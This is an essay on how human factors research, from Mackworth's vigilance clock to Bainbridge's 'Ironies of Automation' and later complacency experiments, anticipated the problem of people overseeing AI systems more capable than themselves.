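# Ironies of automation: how human factors research anticipated the problem of overseeing AI

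## The question, and what was known about supervising machines before 1983

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the study of how people perform in technical systems and how to design those systems around human abilities. Since the 1940s its researchers, mostly psychologists and engineers, have worked on radar stations, cockpits and control rooms. One of their oldest subjects is what happens to a person when a machine takes over a task and the person stays on to watch. Researchers in AI safety, a much younger field, try to prevent AI systems from doing harm. Since 2016 they have studied how people can supervise AI systems whose work they may be unable to check, a similar problem that they call scalable oversight. Did human factors researchers recognise the problem of overseeing AI before AI safety researchers did, and if so, how much of it?

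The answer matters to AI developers because, if the two problems are the same, they can draw on some eighty years of experiments and accident reports. But if the problems only look alike, a remedy that works in a cockpit may not help someone grading a language model's output.

### What the terms cover

In supervisory control, a machine does the task while a person sets goals, watches and steps in when needed. Examples include a pilot flying with the autopilot on and a chemical plant operator watching the instruments while computers adjust the valves. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the phrase in 1970 to describe the operator's move from active controller to something more like an executive, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies Press review of monitoring research.

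In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use "scalable oversight" to mean supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of what a task demands. This supervision consists of labels, reward signals or critiques, and it has to stay reliable after the system becomes as capable as people. The definition of supervisory control does not require the machine to be better than its supervisor, though the machine often is.

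People can oversee a machine at two stages. Run-time oversight means watching, approving or stopping a system while it works. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a plant operator who must check that the automatic system is running correctly and, if it is not, call someone more experienced or take over himself. Training-time oversight means judging a system's outputs so that developers can use those judgements to train it. For example, a rater might read two summaries of a long document and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of steering language models, thousands of such judgements push the model towards the kind of answer that raters preferred.

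Mistakes at these two moments have different consequences. An operator who misses a fault may lose a batch of product or, in a bad case, the plant. A rater who prefers a fluent but wrong summary teaches the model to write more summaries like it. The rater has much more time, since she can reread the document, while the operator may have minutes or seconds. AI safety research deals with oversight at run time as well as in training, so it overlaps with human factors. Bowman and colleagues count as scalable oversight any technique that lets people reliably use or train a model more capable than themselves, and using a model happens at run time.

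### Four tests of anticipation

Almost any two problems involving people and machines are alike in some way, so a claim that human factors researchers anticipated scalable oversight should pass four tests.

The structure has to be the same, in that someone must judge work that they cannot fully check. This is the easiest test to pass, perhaps too easy. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave the ancient example of a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman, who must often have governed his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. The example has the same structure, but it does not show that the Romans had discovered scalable oversight.

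The causes also have to be the same, because different causes need different remedies. A supervisor may let an error through because they are bored, are out of practice, can't keep up with the machine, or never knew enough to judge its work. A rest break helps a supervisor who is tired, but not one who can't follow the proof they are checking.

A finding must also be general. A finding about radar screens anticipates something about AI only if the researchers said, or could readily have said, which feature of radar watching produces the result, so that a reader could recognise the same feature elsewhere.

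Finally, the statement has to lead to a programme of research. A remark in a lecture can be prescient without giving anyone an experiment to run or a design to try.

### Mackworth's clock

Systematic research on people who watch for rare events began during the Second World War. British airborne observers patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines, and the longer they watched, the more blips they missed, despite extensive training and strong motivation. According to the National Academies Press chapter, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Mackworth belonged to Sir Frederick Bartlett's group at Cambridge, which had begun work on aviation and armoured equipment in 1939. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) counts the group's experiments among the earliest on the human side of equipment design.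 Wartime research of this kind also contributed to the formation of the Ergonomics Research Society in early 1950, the subject of *World War II and other historical influences* (Waterson, 2011).

Mackworth devised a very simple version of the radar watch. A 6-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one every second, and occasionally skipped a step. The participant only had to report the skips. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, reports twelve skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about twelve per half-hour. At either rate, at least 99 of every 100 movements were normal.

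Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour's rest between them. According to the National Academies Press chapter, detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Rest after the first half-hour fully restored performance.

Two further conditions tested whether motivation would help. In one, participants kept watch for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse overall, but detection rose sharply after the single message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone, where participants were told to be on high alert and expect more signals. This had no effect. Shalev concludes that making people more aware of a task's purpose does not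 protect them from the decline. *The vigilance decrement (2025)*, a review of 75 years of this research, reports that feedback on performance also reduced the decline in Mackworth's experiments.

The fall over time in a person's ability to detect rare signals is now called the vigilance decrement, and many other laboratories have found it. A figure in the 2025 review, redrawn from a 1963 survey, shows detection falling from about 85 percent to about 75 percent in one laboratory's data, and from roughly 70 percent to a little above 50 in data from two others. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, tried to put the results of 37 studies on common graphs and complained that almost all of them left out critical conditions. Most experimenters gave participants little practice. Few established how often people could detect the signal when fresh, and many averaged their data over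 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the curve. He still found a decline, essentially complete after about 35 minutes, but he judged it small for stationary signals. The decline was larger for moving signals such as Mackworth's pointer, and Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes.

There was also a dispute about what exactly declines. Signal detection theory, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent pressed on vigilance researchers at a symposium in 1961, separates two reasons for missing a signal. One is low sensitivity, usually written as

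d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the proportion of signals that the observer reports, F is the proportion of non-signals that the observer wrongly reports, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The other is a strict criterion: the observer wants more evidence before saying yes. When H and F fall together, d′ may not change at all, and the watcher sees as well as ever but has grown reluctant to speak up. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion in their experiments of 1963 and 1965. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, also in 1963, found a real loss of sensitivity. The 2025 review does not regard the matter as closed, and raises the further possibility that people on a long watch simply stop attending for a while. False reports are so rare in most of these experiments that F is hard to estimate, which was one of Teichner's reasons for rejecting the method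 altogether.

This dispute affects what the finding means for people who supervise machines. The National Academies Press chapter suggests that people may adopt the stricter criterion because they learn from experience how rare the signals are. It also reports that detection improves when signals are more frequent. Together, these results imply that the more reliable a machine is, the worse its supervisor will be at finding its faults, because there are fewer to find. If so, boredom is only part of the problem, and urging supervisors to pay attention is a poor remedy.

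Still, the clock differs from the AI case because anyone who looked at the pointer at the right moment could see that it had skipped. Mackworth's participants missed errors they were well able to judge, so his work bears on one cause of weak oversight but does not meet the structural test.

### The Fitts list

If people are bad at monitoring, perhaps engineers should give them other work. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, that listed what people and machines each do better. People are better at detecting small amounts of light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, doing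 repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once.

Engineers began using the list to design systems. They broke a job into functions, compared the two columns and gave each function to the better performer. This was sensible up to a point, but watching an automatic system for rare faults fits neither column well, because it is very repetitive and also calls for judgement. A list of abilities also doesn't account for how performance changes over time. The clock experiments had already shown that a person who can see a faint signal may no longer report it after forty minutes.

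It also treats the line between the columns as fixed. Nine years later, Norbert Wiener thought the brain would still do better than the machine at some level for a long time, but he expected that level to keep rising.

### Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel, 1960

Norbert Wiener taught mathematics at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, he disputed the common reassurance that people can always interfere with a machine and change its policy, since nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. *Science* printed the lecture on 6 May 1960.

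Wiener answered with the example of a program that played checkers. The simplest such program gives numerical weights to things like pieces gained and mobility, then chooses the move with the highest total. A learning version also periodically reviews past games to work out which weights would have gone best with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the machine could beat the person who had programmed it. It was therefore no longer under the "completely effective control" of its maker.

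Wiener's next point, about time, matters most here. He granted that people may in principle eventually be able to understand anything their machines do. But if understanding takes longer than the operation itself, their criticism comes too late to be relevant, just as a driver may react only after the car has hit the wall. A switch within reach does not help an operator who lacks information about what the machine is doing, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener compared this operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot feel what position he is in. He thought the technique of programming made this worse, because it leaves designer and operator without an effective understanding of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

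So the purpose has to be right before the machine starts. Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Another of his examples is a learning machine that trains on war games to control nuclear weapons. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice national survival. This case combines a training-time problem, because people would have supplied the wrong signal, with a run-time problem, because no one would have time to correct the result.

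Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM and had written the checkers program behind Wiener's example, replied in *Science* on 16 September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, he argued in passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, because the programmer either specified them in advance or laid down the rules from which they follow. He held that anyone who thought otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reports that the press had meanwhile cast Wiener as a new and better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who predicted that machines might take control of mankind.

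Samuel held to his view two years later in *Artificial Intelligence*, where he argued for artificial intelligence as a branch of automation and wrote that it was "neither a myth nor a threat to man" (Samuel, 1962). In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments from about 1981, he praised an earlier paper by Wiener as level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's 1960 article (Samuel, 1981).

Samuel's point is a good answer to talk of machines with a will of their own, but the argument from time does not need the machine to have a will. Even if every purpose in the checkers program is the programmer's, or follows from the programmer's rules, the program can still reach moves that the programmer did not foresee and cannot evaluate before the game is over. The bottle factory likewise did exactly what its owner had asked. A purpose can come from a person without anyone being able to trace its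 consequences soon enough to act.

Wiener's article comes closer to scalable oversight, in structure and generality, than anything else written before 1983. He described people judging what they could not follow, and he did not tie the difficulty to any particular industry. He attributed it mainly to speed and opacity, and said little about fatigue or lost practice. He recommended imagination and care in choosing purposes but offered no research programme, so even a psychologist or engineer who agreed with him entirely would have had little idea what to measure next.

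### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan's work was much more practical. In 1978 he and William Verplank published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. A vehicle of this kind may be too far away for a person to steer moment by moment, so its designers have to settle how much the computer on board may do alone. Sheridan and Verplank arranged the possibilities in ten levels:

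1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
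7. The computer does the whole job and then necessarily tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides that the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and also whether to tell the person.

Along this scale, the person's authority shrinks from choosing to approving, then to vetoing, then to hearing about it afterwards. From level 7 upwards the person's information shrinks too, until at levels 9 and 10 the supervisor knows only what the machine passes on. The scale therefore specified degrees of Wiener's ataxia, and engineers could use it to state exactly how much they were accepting.

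Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe who may decide and who is told about the decision, but not whether the person is competent to decide or still paying attention. Level 5, for example, requires a person to approve each action, and it is the same level whether that person understands the action thoroughly or approves it by habit.

The National Research Council chapter *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) says the field lacked well-developed methods for finding out how an operator pictures the system. It cites Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, as a case in which a wrong mental picture led to disaster. It also says the field had no good principles for designing the supervisor's job, partly because mental workload had proved so hard to measure.

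### Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry, 1980

These questions became urgent in airliners because, by the late 1970s, pilots were already handing long stretches of flight to automatic systems. Earl Wiener, a psychologist at the University of Miami (not the mathematician Norbert Wiener), and Renwick Curry of NASA took up the subject in *Flight-Deck Automation: Promises and Problems* (1980). They used accidents and incidents involving automation to illustrate human factors problems, and offered broad guidelines for designers.

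They also distinguished the automation of control from the automation of monitoring, which a single scale of levels tends to combine. A machine can fly the aircraft while the pilot monitors it, or the pilot can fly while a machine monitors the flight and sounds a warning when something is wrong. A cockpit can have a great deal of one kind of automation and very little of the other. The results of the clock experiments make it attractive to leave the flying to the person and the monitoring to the machine, but most automation had done the opposite.

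Lists in the Fitts tradition credited people with "graceful degradation", meaning that human performance worsens gradually, while a machine's may collapse. In 1983, Bainbridge cited Wiener and Curry for the objection that this would be a bad quality to build into an automatic system, because gradual failure is hard for the person monitoring the system to notice. She also cited them, with the engineer William Rouse, for the view that assigning tasks to people or machines according to which does them best was no longer enough. That approach ignored how the person and computer would work together and how to maintain the skill and motivation of the person who remained.

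Earl Wiener and Curry finally provided a research agenda, with causes that a psychologist could investigate. The problem they described was structurally less like AI oversight than the one in Norbert Wiener's article. Airline pilots know how to fly, and a pilot who looks at the right instrument can usually tell that the autopilot is doing something wrong. The danger was that a competent person would stop looking or slowly lose their competence.

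## 1983: Bainbridge's argument, step by step

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, treated lost attention and lost competence as parts of one problem. She also asked whether even an alert and practised supervisor could check a computer that decides better than they do. Her paper fills five pages of the journal *Automatica*. She had presented an earlier version at a conference in Baden-Baden in September 1982. By then she had spent about twenty years studying how people control industrial processes, including the power supply to steelmaking furnaces. Strauch (2017) reports in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing her paper by November 2016, against 564 for Wiener and Curry's 1980 paper. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues revisited it three decades later, in *The ironies of automation ... still going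 strong at 30?*, to see where the ironies persisted.

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the cockpit. In these plants, computers may run normal operation and shutdown, while people handle start-up and anything abnormal. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Companies automate a plant partly to depend less on the people in it. Yet she argued that those people may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced, because they are left with the work the machines can't do.

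Bainbridge argued that automation may enlarge the operator's problems instead of removing them. She did not claim that automated plants have more accidents than manual ones.

### What designers leave to the operator

Strauch recounts that after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, managers, designers and regulators responded to the operators' errors by calling for operators to be removed from such systems. Bainbridge described the same attitude in designers, who may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to eliminate the job. She found two ironies in this attitude.

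Bainbridge argued that designers make errors too, and that these can be a major source of operating problems. Removing the operator leaves those errors in place and takes away someone who might have caught them. She gave no figures, explaining that the people who had collected the data were reluctant to publish because plants may report some types of error more readily than others and investigators may disagree about where an error came from. Her claim is plausible, but her readers could not tell how many of the problems designers caused.

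The other irony is that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator with the tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate. Engineers who followed the Fitts list gave people the work that people do well, but this operator gets an arbitrary set of tasks, and the designer may have given little thought to the support they require. Most of these tasks involve monitoring the automatic system or taking over from it.

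### What it takes to take over

An experienced operator raising the temperature of a process to a new level makes very few adjustments, and the temperature climbs smoothly and quickly to the target. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far the other way and leaves the temperature swinging around the target. Bainbridge took this contrast from studies in a 1974 collection by Edwards and Lees. Much of the difference lies in how large a correction the operator makes (the gain) and when they make it. These skills suffer particularly when people stop practising, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic system may have become a beginner again.

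Lack of practice also makes the fault harder to find. A practised operator can predict how the plant will respond and act on that prediction, but one who is out of practice has to make a change, wait and interpret the result. If the temperature starts to swing, the cause may be a fault in the plant or the operator's own last correction. Undoing a bad correction adds work. And since operators usually take over because something is wrong, they are likely to need to take unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that a person taking over needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to make operators less skilled, and the emergency makes them busier.

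Operators also need to know how the process behaves so they can diagnose unusual situations. Those who work out for themselves how to control a plant form beliefs about what it may do, and use these to generate strategies to try. Bainbridge argued that people who only monitor an automated plant have trouble acquiring and retrieving this knowledge. People retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and she asked readers to think of a subject they had passed a school exam in and not thought about since. Operators also develop this knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. She thought classroom teaching without practical exercises was a poor substitute, because trainees would have no framework for making sense of the material and would probably forget most of it.

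This led Bainbridge to worry about future operators. The people monitoring automatic plants in 1983 had mostly controlled those plants by hand, and the systems were "riding on their skills". Later generations could not be expected to have those skills, because they would never have done the manual work that developed them. If she was right, a company could automate a plant and credit the design for years of good results that depended partly on the operators' earlier experience. Problems would appear only as those operators retired. This was a prediction in 1983, and Bainbridge reported it as a concern in the field without citing a study.

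Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Bainbridge called this knowledge working storage, and it is close to what researchers later called situation awareness, a person's understanding of what a system is doing now and what it will do next. She stressed that operators keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have already worked out from the instrument readings, including plans for their next actions, rather than a list of the readings themselves. These predictions and plans take time to build. Manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer does not have that time, and must act on minimal information until they can check and think.

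Strauch presents the paper as an extension of work by Jens Rasmussen, who studied operators at Denmark's Risø laboratory. Bainbridge has firmly rejected this. She objects that Rasmussen's models left out how people build up an overview of a changing situation, and says that one of the key issues in her paper is that operators lack this overview when they take over.

The three losses have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another. An hour on a simulator may restore an operator's manual skill, but the operator still won't know what the plant has been doing earlier that day.

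### Watching a machine that seldom fails

A company might try to avoid these problems by asking the operator only to watch, and to call a supervisor if something looks wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that the supervisor will then have to take over, and will be no better at it without regular practice.

Bainbridge also cited Mackworth to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is humanly impossible. This goes further than the evidence, since people still detect many signals in the second hour of a watch. But her practical conclusion, that a plant needs an automatic alarm that makes a noise, still holds if one missed fault can wreck the plant, because catching most faults is then not good enough.

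Alarms can also fail, and the operator then has to notice the failure. But operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively if it has been working acceptably for a long time. A classic way to keep them attentive was to make them log the instrument readings, though Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She did not think manual control was a complete answer either, because manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they are using but may be just as poor at noticing changes in the others.

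Bainbridge also doubted that people would readily accept the job. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She wrote that monitoring is very boring but carries great responsibility, and gives operators no chance to acquire or maintain the abilities that responsibility requires. It also threatens their status, which depends partly on skill. Operators whose work no longer required skill might insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status the job no longer justified. But automation itself was not always to blame for low morale. In a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues (1979), operators reported less stress and better health when their processes were easy to control, whether people or adequate automatic systems controlled them.

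### "An impossible task"

A practised, informed and alert operator could still have judged the machine's work despite the problems described so far. Bainbridge then described a more serious irony that applies even to such an operator. The company installed the automatic system because it could do the job better than the operator, yet the company now asks the operator to check that the system is doing the job well.

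Part of the difficulty is knowing what correct behaviour looks like. In batch processing, for example, a temperature may have to follow a particular path over several hours, so a reading that is right at noon may be wrong at two o'clock. Special training or displays can help.

The computer's speed and the complexity of its decisions are harder to deal with. If engineers can fully specify how to make a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. To check the computer in real time, the operator would have to repeat its work at the same speed, which no operator can do. Bainbridge concluded that people can monitor such decisions only at a "meta-level", judging whether a decision is acceptable without checking that the computer followed its rules. For example, if a computer adjusts a dozen valves every second to keep a chemical reaction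 on course, an operator can't confirm each adjustment but can check whether the temperature looks reasonable for this stage and whether the product is coming out right.

Bainbridge wrote that the monitor "has been given an impossible task" because the operator lacks a reliable standard for deciding what is acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement and intuitive reasoning were not good enough, the operator has only that same judgement with which to assess the result. When the two disagree, the computer may have failed, or it may have taken account of something the operator missed. An operator who accepts every decision is not checking anything, but one who rejects whatever looks wrong may reject the decisions in which the computer improves on human judgement.

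The conclusion holds only under certain conditions, some of which she stated. Her argument about speed concerns checking in real time, so it does not rule out an engineer spending a week going through the computer's records. Her argument about judgement applies only if the computer was installed because human judgement was inadequate. Many companies install computers because they are cheaper or do not get tired, and the operator's judgement may then be sound. She did not discuss the fact that people can often recognise a bad result they would not have known how to prevent. An operator who could never have calculated the valve settings can still see that the vessel is boiling over. This helps only if bad decisions produce visible results soon enough for the operator to act.

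Even with these limits, the passage meets the structural test of anticipation, as Norbert Wiener's 1960 article did. Bainbridge adds to Wiener's argument about time by asking which decisions a person should accept, a question that someone with inadequate judgement may be unable to answer however much time they have.

### Fewer failures, more of them missed

If operators watch a system less well when it is more reliable, improving the system has two opposite effects on safety. It fails less often, but operators miss a larger share of the failures. Bainbridge did not put numbers on this, so the figures below are invented. They describe three versions of a plant during 10,000 hours of operation.

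| Failures | Share that the operator misses | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 50 | 30% | 15 |
| 10 | 60% | 6 |

The number of failures missed is the total number of failures multiplied by the share the operator misses. When engineers halve the failures from 100 to 50, the share missed triples from 10 to 30 percent, so the operator misses 15 failures instead of 10. Halving the failures would have reduced the number missed only if the share missed had stayed below 20 percent. When engineers cut failures to 10, the operator misses 60 percent of them, but that is only 6 failures. Even an operator who missed every failure would miss no more than 10.

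Weaker monitoring can therefore cancel an improvement in reliability, but a large enough improvement reduces the number of missed failures even if the operator notices none of them. Total damage could still be greater in the most reliable plant than in the original if each missed failure did more than about 1.7 times as much damage. That could happen if the remaining failures are the strange ones that the engineers did not foresee. The operator may also mishandle some of the failures they notice, especially if they get to practise on only four of them in 10,000 hours.

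Finding out which row resembles a real plant requires measurement. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people detect failures, cites a later experiment in which people were worse at detecting failures when the automation was more reliable. But the outcome depends on the size of this effect, which Bainbridge's argument doesn't specify.

### Making the machine easier to watch

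Bainbridge gave about as much space to remedies as to problems, and found a fault in nearly every remedy. Where someone must notice a rare event quickly, she recommended alarms, if necessary with alarms to monitor the alarms, because an operator in a large plant could not otherwise find the right part of it in time. But many flashing red lights confuse people, so she preferred that the system also analyse the alarms.

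Displays can show the operator the correct value of each variable. If that value changes during a batch, a computer can calculate it and show it on a screen. Bainbridge noted that this brings back the original problem, because an operator will not watch the screen if the computer hardly ever fails, and a computer that can generate the correct values could itself compare them with the actual ones. Operators who rely on the screen may also struggle if it goes blank in an emergency. She thought it sensible, if ironic, to keep directly wired instruments for the most important information and use computer displays for the detail.

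Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a good controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank springs a slow leak. The controller keeps the level steady by opening the inlet further, and the level starts to fall only once the inlet is fully open. By then the leak may be too large to manage. She proposed that the automatic system monitor variables for unusual movements as well as wrong values. In this example, it would report that the inlet was opening more than usual.

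A 1968 experiment with pilots shows how much the visibility of a failure can matter. Gawron reports that Vreuls and colleagues introduced autopilot failures during simulated landing approaches. Pilots failed to notice in 39 of 216 cases when the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but in only 5 of 216 when it drifted by a quarter of a degree per second. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect that the autopilot had stopped and 7.2 seconds to detect the drift. A warning light reduced the number of misses, which supports Bainbridge's case for alarms. Some pilots who noticed that something was wrong still misidentified the fault or disconnected the wrong part of the autopilot.

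Bainbridge's most direct reply to the impossible task was to change how the computer decides. If a person must monitor the details, she wrote, the computer has to use methods and criteria, and work at a rate, that the person can follow, even where this is not the most efficient way. Otherwise an operator who doubts a decision can't trace it back to the point of disagreement. The company therefore gives up some of the speed or quality for which it bought the computer. This makes the remedy least attractive where the computer has the greatest advantage, and Bainbridge did not say how much efficiency is worth giving up.

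### Does checking make things worse?

People detect frequent signals better than rare ones, so designers often proposed adding artificial signals to keep operators alert. Bainbridge warned against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She also cited a study by Arye Ephrath in which the whole system performed worse when a computer helped, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer's decisions added to their work.

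This striking result suggests that the harm from conscientious oversight can outweigh the benefit of the help, but her paper gives very little evidence for it. Bainbridge described the study in one sentence, without giving the task, the number of participants or the size of the effect, and cited a talk at a NATO symposium in Roskilde, Denmark, in August 1980. Rasmussen and Rouse (1981) edited the proceedings, *Human Detection and Diagnosis of System Failures*, but she listed the talk separately from the chapter that Ephrath published there with Laurence Young.

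In *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, Ephrath and Young (1981) considered whether a person should work the controls or supervise an automatic controller. According to Bainbridge, they found that overall performance was better with manual control when there was only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, which was more complex. She took this to mean that computer help is best at higher workloads.

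Other experiments of the time also gave conflicting results on whether people notice failures better while controlling or while watching. Gawron reports that in 1977 Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft without visibility. The pilots missed failures only in the part of the flying they were doing by hand, never in the part the autopilot was doing. Kessel and Wickens used a simpler task, tracking a moving target, and repeatedly found that participants detected failures faster and more accurately when they were in control.

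William Rouse suggested in 1981 that both could be right. Controlling helps if it gives the person useful clues about a failure and leaves enough attention free to use them. Otherwise it only adds work. Someone steering by hand feels at once that the response has changed, unless steering takes all their attention. Bainbridge summed up her problem as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone still in control can do. Rouse's suggestion qualifies that summary, which fits the need for practice and for a current picture of the plant but not the detection of every kind of failure.

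### Keeping the operator able to take over

Bainbridge argues that how a system should respond to a failure depends partly on how quickly things go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down so that nobody has to take over. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise it. A person can take over if the process can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening.

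Some failures, such as those in a pressurised water reactor, may develop within seconds and without warning. Even an operator who fully understood the state of the plant could not respond in time, so the response has to be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. Bainbridge wrote that if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, no one should build the process. This is the only remedy in the paper that involves giving up the machine. It follows from the operator's limits, since assigning a person to watch an unsafe process does not make it safe if that person cannot act in time.

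For failures of intermediate speed, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them. This takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. It also requires trainers to understand the system's failures well enough to cover every category, which is demanding. If a failure requires more actions than a person can perform in the time available, the machine has to do some of them.

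Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift to keep up their ordinary skills. She seems to have expected resistance, adding that if the suggestion was laughable, the company must provide simulator practice instead. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Still pictures of a control panel can teach them to recognise certain faults, provided that the fault is visible once the readings have settled and the plant can be left until then. For faults that show up in how the readings change, operators need a simulator that displays those changes.

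No simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, because someone has to program each fault. Even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the plant will behave if the fault has never happened. A simulator can still present rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. Because learning specific responses will not prepare anyone for an unforeseen event, Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies and letting people practise solving problems with the information they have.

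Written procedures have the same gap. They can't cover every possibility, so companies rely on the operator to notice when a procedure doesn't apply and fill in what it leaves out. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to the discipline itself, arguing that training, procedures and good design work only because of the human variability they aim to control.

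Operators get plenty of experience of thinking about the process in a plant with frequent alarms, but none in a plant that almost never needs them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, which she called perhaps the final irony. A company that automates to save labour must also pay to train people for work they will hardly ever do. A manager looking at a long record of trouble-free operation will find it hard to see why that training is worth paying for.

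### Leaving the person in charge, with help

The last part of the paper considers the reverse arrangement, in which the person stays in control and the computer assists. Bainbridge thought this was promising but did not think it would remove the ironies. If operators merely carry out the computer's instructions, the computer might as well operate the equipment itself. If they follow its advice, they react more slowly and less smoothly than when they work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in being "intelligent".

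She had a similar doubt about very clear displays. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better the more they have to think about its meaning. Operators might therefore learn little about a plant from a display so clear that it required no thought, and not know what to do when conditions became abnormal. Bainbridge presented this as speculation and noted that such a display would still be best for fast reactions.

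A person who shares work with a computer also needs to know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise, the same problems arise as in a human team whose members are unsure who is responsible for what. People also do not always hand over work when help would be most useful. Bainbridge quoted Sinaiko's 1972 observation that operators seemed content to let the computer assign most of the tasks when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy.

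The effect on people's thinking also varied with the situation. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots who used an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. They planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they no longer had to fly at the same time. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers, but are less effective under time pressure.

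## 1990 to 2025: experiments on people who monitor automation

Bainbridge had little data, but from about 1990 psychologists tested her claims directly, often using desktop flight simulators in which they could make the automation fail at chosen moments. In a typical experiment, some participants did a task themselves while others watched a machine do it, and the experimenters compared how many faults each group caught and how quickly they reacted.

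### Watching while doing something else

Mackworth's participants had nothing to do but watch, whereas a pilot monitors automation while doing other work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in a simulated flight over four half-hour sessions. Participants did a tracking task by hand, managed the fuel, and monitored an automatic routine for detecting malfunctions so that they could catch any it missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed either low or high throughout for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

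After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed. The experimenters called this automation-induced complacency. The term now usually means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Researchers later disputed whether experiments like this one could show complacency in this sense.

When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. They did badly only when other tasks competed for their attention, so the problem is probably not the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth found in observers who had nothing else to do. Removing one of the other tasks might help more than a rest break.

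The experiment is weaker evidence for Bainbridge's claim that people watch a machine less well the more reliable it is, because it compared steady with changing reliability, and the steady group included people whose automation was consistently unreliable. It supports the claim that people stop watching automation once its behaviour seems settled. The later experiment that Gawron cites, in which people caught fewer failures when the automation was more reliable, is more direct evidence for Bainbridge's claim.

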